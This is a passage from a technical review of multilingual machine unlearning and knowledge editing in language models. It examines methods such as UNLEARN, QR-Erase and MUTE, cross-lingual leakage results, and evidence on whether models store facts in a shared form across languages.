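$$W' = W-\alpha T'-(1-\alpha)T$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to MUTE's. When $\alpha$ is 1, the method subtracts only what is unique to the forget material. Lower values also remove more of the overlap, which strengthens forgetting but puts related knowledge at greater risk.

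It isn't obvious why this should work. Two networks can learn the same thing with very different weights, so a matrix trained from a random start may not match anything in the original model. The same researchers give an explanation that is easier to follow in a later paper, *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), which describes the matrices as the weight changes associated with the forget and retain data. Subtracting them would then roughly undo the training that taught the facts.

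In the 2024 results, the second step, separation, preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability with only slightly less forgetting. Llama 2 70B originally scored 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.99 on plain arithmetic. Removing GSM8K without separation cut these scores to 0.02 and 0.63. With separation, they were 0.09 and 0.96.

Lizzo and Heck tried the reverse, removing arithmetic while keeping GSM8K, but the arithmetic score stayed at 0.83. They suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie almost entirely within those for GSM8K, which leaves little to subtract. The same problem could arise for any fact that closely resembles what the model should keep.

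### From English to other languages

For the cross-lingual tests, Lizzo and Heck made models unlearn 20 TOFU authors in one language and tested them in others. These are the results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. Utility in Spanish was 0.59 beforehand. FLAT is a method that trains on the forget examples alone:

| Method | Forgetting test, English (p) | Forgetting test, Spanish (p) | Utility, Spanish |
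|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.029 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.084 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.42 |
| UNLEARN | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.51 |

UNLEARN was the only method to reach the required 0.1 in either language, and it kept the most utility in Spanish. The gap between it and the other methods is very large, but gradient difference and NPO nearly destroyed the model's utility in Spanish, so their failures there may reflect damage to the model rather than surviving facts.

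UNLEARN's success depends on the model. With two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, it passed in English but failed in Spanish. It also failed in Spanish after unlearning in Spanish itself, so the problem was not just transfer between languages. Newer models gave better results. The figures are p-values after unlearning in English:

| Language of the test | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Mixtral | Magistral | Aya-23 |
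|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 0.187 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.293 | 0.201 | 0.211 | 0.263 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.085 | – | – | 0.040 |
| Chinese, characters | – | – | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Llama 4 came closer to passing in Hindi than Llama 3 did, and it kept 79% of its Hindi utility, compared with 69% for Llama 3. Magistral also came closer in Chinese than Mixtral, an older model from the same company. No model passed in Hindi or Chinese written in their usual scripts.

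Some of Magistral's success in European languages may be due to its having learned the facts weakly. Before unlearning, its p-values were about 0.01 in English, Spanish and Italian, whereas Mixtral's were below 10⁻¹². The taught Magistral was thus already fairly similar to a model that had never learned the facts, so UNLEARN had less to remove.

### How much does a pass prove?

Lizzo and Heck describe the test as TOFU does, so a pass means only that it found no clear difference from the reference model.

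Even when UNLEARN passed, the p-values suggest that the unlearned models still differ from the reference models. In the main results for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, UNLEARN passed 41 times, all with p-values between 0.11 and 0.32. If the unlearned models behaved like reference models, p-values should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, and about three-quarters of the passes should have been above 0.32. The 41 results are not independent, but such a tight cluster just above the threshold is hard to explain by chance.

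The threshold also affects how UNLEARN compares with other methods. At 0.05, which Maini and colleagues mention as the common threshold, FLAT also passes in English with all three models. It still fails by a wide margin in Spanish, so UNLEARN's advantage across languages doesn't depend on the threshold.

Some of the reported figures also disagree. Lizzo and Heck give two p-values, 0.215 and 0.334, for Mixtral tested in English after unlearning in English. Both pass, but they differ by more than many of the models in the table above differ from each other.

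Lizzo and Heck themselves now warn against overinterpreting a pass on the test. They distinguish "behavioral forgetting", which the test measures, from the stronger goal of making information inaccessible by any route. They argue that no test of a model's behaviour can certify that unlearning has achieved the stronger goal.

### Unlearning several languages together

UNLEARN did better in the difficult scripts when Lizzo and Heck unlearned in several languages jointly and tested the model in another. Four tests that failed after unlearning in English alone passed after joint unlearning. In Hindi, Llama 4's p-value rose from 0.085 to 0.123 and Aya-23's from 0.040 to 0.201. In Chinese, Aya-23's rose from 0.046 to 0.124 and Magistral's from 0.021 to 0.141.

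Joint unlearning isn't always stronger than unlearning in a single other language, although they conclude that it is. In Spanish, Aya-23's p-value was 0.165 after joint unlearning and 0.248 after unlearning in English alone. Such comparisons mean little when both results are passes, because above the threshold a higher p-value doesn't show that a model has forgotten more.

The gains in Hindi and Chinese may also come mostly from the romanised form of each language, which was presumably among the jointly unlearned languages. Unlearning in romanised Hindi alone had already made Aya-23 pass in Devanagari, and unlearning in pinyin alone had brought Magistral to 0.127 in Chinese characters. Leaving out the romanised form would show whether English, Spanish and Italian together can do what English alone cannot.

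### Removing the shared part

In their most direct test of the idea, Lizzo and Heck started with the subspaces that UNLEARN finds for the same facts in different languages. These subspaces overlap considerably. They called the overlap the shared part and the rest of each language's subspace its language-specific part, then removed one part at a time.

Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in all the languages while keeping good utility. Removing one language's specific part made the model forget mainly in that language, modestly reduced utility there, and left the other languages almost unchanged. Lizzo and Heck infer that the facts are stored mainly in the shared part and that the language-specific parts contribute less.

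The second result complicates this, because the model passed the forgetting test in one language while the shared part was intact. That should not happen if the facts are mainly in the shared part. A developer who tested only that language would conclude that unlearning had worked, even though the model could still give the facts in every other language. Removing a random part of the weights of the same size would also be a useful comparison.

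This version of UNLEARN is another way of using a multilingual forget set, because finding the shared part requires the forget material in every language concerned. A developer therefore still has to translate the material.

Lizzo and Heck's later method, QR-Erase, finds the subspace with a faster calculation. Its layer-localised version combines subtraction with a choice of layers, changing only those where the forget matrix is larger than average. It therefore picks layers by how strongly they are tied to the forget material, whereas MUTE picks them by how similarly they represent different languages.

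Restricting the layers helped a great deal with arithmetic, which UNLEARN had struggled to remove. In Llama 3 70B, the arithmetic score was 0.83 after ordinary UNLEARN and 0.20 after the layer-localised version, with no further loss on related maths problems. The gains across languages were small. When unlearning was done in English, restricting the layers raised the p-value in Spanish from 0.197 to 0.218 and utility from 0.51 to 0.53.

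QR-Erase also appears to show UNLEARN passing in Hindi, with a p-value of 0.174. That p-value and the utility beside it are identical to the earlier results for romanised Hindi, so the table doesn't show that either method has solved the problem of Hindi in its own script.

### Are these methods better than a multilingual forget set?

MUTE uses forget examples in three languages, and the published comparisons don't show whether changing one layer adds any benefit beyond those examples. Li and colleagues compared MUTE only with gradient ascent, and did not test LingTea or unlearn in all seven languages. Lizzo and Heck compared UNLEARN with methods such as NPO and FLAT, each applied in a single language.

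Two independent benchmarks, Hwang and colleagues' μ²-Bench and *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, do not test MUTE or UNLEARN, although μ²-Bench cites both research groups.

The headline figures also can't be compared across studies. Skow and colleagues found that, on average, 36% of access remained in the held-out languages after unlearning in three languages, while MUTE's figure was 1%. But Skow and colleagues required their models to produce answers in the held-out language, and used a stopping rule to guard against over-suppression in the source languages. MUTE had no such rule, which may explain its lowest scores as much as the layer it changed does.

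## What do the results say about how a model stores facts across languages?

The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which models represent much of what they know about a person or thing in a form shared across several languages, but retrieving and expressing a particular fact depends partly on the language. How much two languages share varies with their scripts, the model and probably the fact. Ordinary unlearning often suppresses answers without removing the underlying knowledge, so leakage figures are weaker evidence about storage than they seem.

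### Three hypotheses

Suppose a model can give Carmen Montenegro's genre in both English and Hindi. It may have a single shared store, which holds the fact once and has separate machinery for putting the answer into each language. It may have separate copies, one that English questions reach and one that Hindi questions reach. Or it may have a mixture of the two. These hypotheses predict different results:

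| Experiment | Shared store | Separate copies | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach in English, ask in Hindi | The question reaches the fact, but the model may fail to answer in Hindi | The question doesn't reach the fact | The question sometimes reaches the fact |
| Teach in English and Hindi, unlearn in English | Lost in both if the store changes, only in English if the output changes | Lost only in English | Lost in English, weaker in Hindi |
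| Add Spanish to the forget set, test in Hindi | No further loss once the store is gone | No loss in Hindi | Further loss in Hindi |

A mixture could mean that a model shares some facts between languages and stores separate copies of others, or that a single fact has both a shared part and traces specific to each language. This hypothesis is the easiest to confirm because almost any partial result fits it. It is informative only if it specifies which languages share a fact and how much of it they share.

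### Why leakage and transfer don't settle the question

If a model can still give a fact in Hindi after unlearning it in English, it may store a separate Hindi copy, or unlearning may have blocked only the English answer and left intact a copy that both languages share.

If the Hindi answer disappears, the model may have stored one copy of the fact for both languages. Or unlearning may have damaged the model's Hindi, as the loss of neighbouring facts in the CLLPU benchmark suggests. A model can also learn to refuse any question about Montenegro, and it could do so in both languages while still holding two copies of the fact.

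Some runs by Xiang and colleagues are harder to explain by damage. Their Qwen model was taught the facts in all five languages, so it could have formed a separate Chinese copy of them. Unlearning in English, German or Russian alone lowered its Chinese score of 100 by only 7 or 8 points. Unlearning in all three together lowered it by 68 points, with a margin of error of 18, although none of the forget examples was in Chinese. The Chinese score for the other authors fell by 1 point.

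Separate copies can't easily explain that. A single store doesn't fully explain it either, because unlearning in English alone should have been enough if it had changed the store. Perhaps unlearning in three languages at once can't be done through changes specific to each language, so the training has to alter something they share. A simpler possibility is that the joint run had a larger effect because it had three times as many forget examples and so trained for longer. The effect was also much weaker in Gemma2-9B, where unlearning in the same three languages together removed 34 of 90 points in Chinese, compared with 11, 10 and 5 points when each was unlearned separately.

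The six-language experiment by Skow and colleagues also suggests a mixture of shared and language-specific storage, since each language they added to the forget set further reduced access to the facts in the held-out languages. However, some of that loss may have been damage to the model.

### Reaching a fact without being able to express it

Telling a model to answer in the learning language helps to show whether a question reached a fact that the model couldn't put into words. The table shows how many points this instruction added when Xiang and colleagues gave it to Qwen, compared with answering in the language of the question:

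| Learning language | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Russian questions | Turkish questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | +29 | +61 | +30 | +27 |
| Chinese | +11 | – | +10 | +12 | +12 |
| German | +33 | +22 | – | +5 | +18 |
| Russian | +20 | +8 | +15 | – | +7 |
| Turkish | +33 | +11 | +22 | +17 | – |

The instruction raised the English-taught model's score on German questions from 11 to about 72, not far below its 93 on English questions. The model must have been retrieving the fact for most of those German questions even without the instruction. Since it had never seen these facts in German, this is strong evidence against fully separate copies for each language.

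The other scores give less support to the idea of a single store shared across languages. Scores on Turkish questions about facts learned in English rose only to about 37. When the model had learned the facts in Chinese, scores on questions in the other four languages reached at most about 26 points with the instruction, compared with 82 for Chinese questions. For these language pairs, putting the answer into words can't be the only obstacle, unless the model often ignored the instruction.

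Xiang and colleagues take the correlation of 0.50 between these gains and the transfer of forgetting as a sign that both depend on the same internal link between languages. But script may explain much of the correlation. In the six cases where both languages use the Latin alphabet, the gain averages 32 points and the transfer of forgetting 28. In the other 14 cases, the averages are 15 and 6. The correlation within each group, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.04 for the Latin-alphabet cases and 0.28 for the others. These groups are too small to rule out a direct link, but shared spelling, especially of names, could raise both the gain and the transfer even if they have no deeper connection.

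### Where unlearning changes the model

To see what unlearning does inside the model, Xiang and colleagues compared the model's activity in each layer at the last token of each question. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. An English question and its translation stayed similar through most of the layers and diverged only towards the end, as the model prepared to answer in different languages. When they told the model to answer every question in English, the late divergence was much smaller. The instruction may have caused some of this reduction, because it put an English sentence at the end of the prompt, where they measured the activity.

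Unlearning in English hardly changed this pattern in the early and middle layers. For the same question, the model's activity before and after unlearning was almost the same through about the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly affects how the model produces an answer and leaves most of the earlier processing intact.

Chinese is a partial exception. Activity on Chinese questions changed somewhat more in the earlier layers, and the average activity for the forget questions shifted markedly between about layers 8 and 18. In a two-dimensional projection, the taught and unlearned models were already clearly separate by layer 10 for Chinese questions but mostly stayed in the same cluster for English ones.

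These measurements show where activity differs, but not which weights caused the difference. Each layer builds on the one before, so a small early change can grow into a large late one. Xiang and colleagues warn that similar activity doesn't prove that a model is retrieving the same fact. They also reported these comparisons only for models trained to refuse, and such training would probably affect the late layers, which determine the output words.

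They also argue that the knowledge remained because, after unlearning, the model's activity did not return to that of the base model, which had never learned about any of the authors. This argument is weaker because a proper reference model would have learned about the other 198 authors, so its activity would differ from the base model's too.

Their best evidence for suppression is that they recovered much of the knowledge. They recovered about half of what Qwen had lost and about 90% of what Gemma had lost, using access to the models' internal activity but no further training or forgotten answers. Random disturbances of the same size recovered much less. They also recovered much of the lost knowledge from Gemma models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, with recovery scores between 42 and 81% depending on the language. All these figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose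 the settings that worked best on the forgotten facts themselves. The knowledge they could not recover from Qwen may be gone, or their method may have missed it.

An intervention derived from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages, and one derived from Chinese questions worked too. This suggests that the same mechanism suppresses the answers in all five languages. It doesn't show that the languages share one stored copy of each fact, because that mechanism could also suppress five separate copies.

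### Where unlearning acts and where it should act

MUTE's tests seem to contradict these findings. Changing a late layer removed nothing in those tests, but ordinary unlearning seems to work mostly through late layers.

Xiang and colleagues let training change every weight and looked at where the effects appeared, while Li and colleagues let it change only one layer and looked at whether the model forgot. Training probably makes whatever changes lower the forget loss most easily, so a developer who wants to remove the fact may need to force the change into earlier layers. MUTE's near-zero scores don't yet prove that this works.

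The two groups' results do disagree about which layers the languages share in Qwen2.5-7B, which both groups used. MUTE's measures select layers 19 to 24 of 28, roughly where ordinary unlearning starts to have visible effects. The similarity curves instead suggest that languages are close through most of the earlier layers, and MUTE's better result at layer 12 supports this.

Lizzo and Heck's removal experiment is the most direct test of the three hypotheses. If each language had its own complete copy of the facts, some answers should have survived the removal of the shared part, but the model passed the forgetting test in every language. Lizzo and Heck interpret each language-specific part as a small component of the stored fact, but removing that part would have the same effect if it held no facts and only helped the model retrieve them or put them into words. The experiment therefore fits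 a shared store with language-specific output at least as well as it fits a mixture.

### How models recall ordinary facts

Studying facts learned in pretraining avoids the complications of unlearning. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied three multilingual models by copying internal activity from one question into the processing of another. They divide recall into two steps, in which the model first builds up information about the subject, such as a city or an author, and then extracts the attribute the question asks for. They found that the first step did not depend on language, but the second did. The activity at the last token encoded both the language of the question and the kind of information to extract.

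This suggests how English unlearning could fail in Hindi even if both languages use the same information about Montenegro. Unlearning might disrupt how the model extracts her genre for English questions without changing the information itself.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the logit lens to check whether the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers before the model answered in another language. In some failures, the English answer appeared but the model did not translate it. Far more often, the correct answer did not appear in English either. If the logit lens is a fair guide, models often fail on questions about ordinary facts before the output stage, unlike with most German questions about facts that Qwen had learned in English.

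Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found evidence for both shared and separate storage in mBERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 103 languages. They gave it statements with a missing word and recorded which neurons were most active when it filled the gap correctly. For a statement about where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German had similar patterns, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. On average, two languages had an overlap of 0.24, or about 19 of their 50 most active neurons. (Confusingly, they call the separate kind of storage "language-independent", which in most of this research means the opposite.)

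Zhao and colleagues also looked for facts that mBERT knew in a language even though the relevant names never appeared together in that language's Wikipedia. Such facts might have come from another language, but many were easy to guess. The model could infer from the name alone that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, or that someone called Go Hyeon-jeong speaks Korean. After removing these cases, they found only a few facts that had probably crossed between languages, such as which network first aired *Crime & Punishment*. Their check of Wikipedia could miss a fact expressed in other words, and mBERT is much smaller than current models and built differently.

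A model that answers consistently in two languages may have learned the fact twice, so consistent answers don't prove that it shares the fact between them. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) measured how similarly models rank the possible answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not the top answer is right. Average consistency was low, at 25% for the three-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. The best predictor of consistency was how many word pieces two languages have in common, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.80, while similarity in grammar predicted little.

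A model could still give different answers in related languages when the wording differed. BLOOM's answer to a question about where David Cameron worked was London in Russian but Moscow in Ukrainian, and the two versions of the question shared few word pieces. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts may spread mainly through shared word pieces rather than through a deeper representation of meaning. Their evidence is mostly correlational, but it supports the idea that spelling explains some of the forgetting shared by English, German and Turkish.

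Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether languages share a representation of a fact, by adapting methods that edit a fact in one language (*Beneath the Surface of Consistency*). They found that a model could answer consistently in two languages without a shared representation, especially if the scripts differed. Script similarity was a dominant factor in whether languages shared a fact, which matches the unlearning results for Qwen.

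### What happens when researchers edit a fact

Editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer. If all languages used the same stored fact, one might expect an English edit to change the answer in all of them.

Qi and colleagues tried this on six facts in BLOOM, using false replacements so that the model couldn't have already learned them. After an English edit changed Steve Jobs's employer to Microsoft, Microsoft's score relative to Apple rose from 0.07 to 0.88 in Spanish and from 0.01 to 0.76 in Vietnamese. It rose only from 0.05 to 0.19 in Hungarian and from 0.01 to 0.09 in Greek. The other facts showed the same pattern. However, Hungarian and Greek were not among BLOOM's training languages, so the contrast may be weak evidence about languages that a model has learned well.

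Newer models also show uneven transfer. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. On the paper's set of false facts, the method that worked best in English had a rate of 97% in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

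To explain the losses, they compared two changes at the edited layer. One is $r_1$, the change that the English edit makes for an English question. The other is $r_2$, the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would make for the Hindi question. They split $r_2$ into a part along the English change, $\gamma r_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $r_2^{\perp}$. A Hindi question triggers the English change only at some strength $\alpha$, so the missing part is $g=r_2-\alpha r_1$. Its size relative to the English change is

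$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

For Hindi, $\gamma$ averaged 0.23, $\alpha$ 0.03 and the relative size of the right-angled part 0.90. The two terms are therefore about 0.04 and 0.81, so about 95% of the gap lies in directions the English edit can't supply. Results were similar for German, Urdu and Chinese. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact only reduced the right-angled part to between 0.77 and 0.80.

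*CLM-Bench* (2026) reports much the same for Chinese and English. The change that edits a fact in one language was nearly orthogonal to the change needed in the other, and a model could give a different edited answer in each language.

These results are compatible with a shared store, although they look like evidence for separate copies. A Hindi edit's direction may differ from an English edit's because it has to make the model produce a Hindi word instead of an English one. Verma and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer they edit isn't necessarily where the model retrieves the fact.

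The directions are still somewhat related. Going by the averages, the English and Hindi changes are roughly 75 degrees apart and the English and German ones roughly 63 degrees apart, whereas random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be very close to 90 degrees apart. But much of this overlap may be common to all edits and not specific to a fact, since the English change for a fact predicted less than 4% of the variation in the change needed in another language.

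Verma and colleagues then trained Llama to represent translations of the same fact more similarly. With one editing method, Hindi questions then triggered an edit made in English more strongly (0.62, up from 0.03), but the edit's success in Hindi barely changed, from 49.6 to 50.2%. In German, success fell from 73 to 61%. Representing the questions more similarly was not enough to make the model share the new answer across languages.

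Editing is also a harder test than unlearning of whether languages share a stored fact. For an English edit to carry over to Hindi, the model must give a particular new answer in Hindi, while unlearning only requires it to stop giving the old one. An English intervention could therefore stop the model from giving the old Hindi answer even if it couldn't make the model give a new one.

### From planted facts to pretraining

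Most of the unlearning evidence comes from invented facts that researchers taught to models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues warn that their results may not fully apply to knowledge from pretraining, and cite work suggesting that the two kinds of knowledge respond differently to unlearning.

A planted fact appears in one or two wordings, equally often in each language the researchers choose. Facts in pretraining text are spread far less evenly across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within each language, a model recalled facts better if they appeared more often in its training text. It recalled Russian facts with more than 1,000 occurrences almost perfectly. A model may thus learn a well-known fact thoroughly from text in many languages, while a private person's address may appear in just one.

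Well-known facts most resemble the facts that researchers taught in several languages, which leaked heavily after unlearning in English alone. Well-known facts could leak even more, because pretraining includes many wordings of them in each language. But pretraining on varied text may also lead a model to share more of what it stores between languages than a few passes over a small file would, which could reduce leakage. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

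Experiments with planted facts may overstate how easily a model can recall a fact in other languages when it appears in only one. Repeated fine-tuning strongly reinforces the answer in the language the model learned it in, while a single mention in pretraining probably doesn't. The limited transfer in mBERT and the frequent early failures in *Paths Not Taken* suggest that ordinary facts often don't transfer to other languages.

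The planted facts are therefore better evidence about what unlearning can do than about how much real knowledge a model shares across languages. They show that a model can stop giving an answer and still have the knowledge behind it. This can happen however the model learned the fact, though the way it learned the fact may affect how much of the knowledge survives.

It is also unclear how the results change with model size. Qi and colleagues found that consistency between languages rose by only about 2 percentage points when BLOOM grew from 560 million to 3 billion parameters. Yet Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size, differed greatly on German questions about facts learned in English. Something other than size, such as the mix of languages in pretraining, must account for most of that gap, so we can't safely generalize from either model to the much larger ones that most people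 use.
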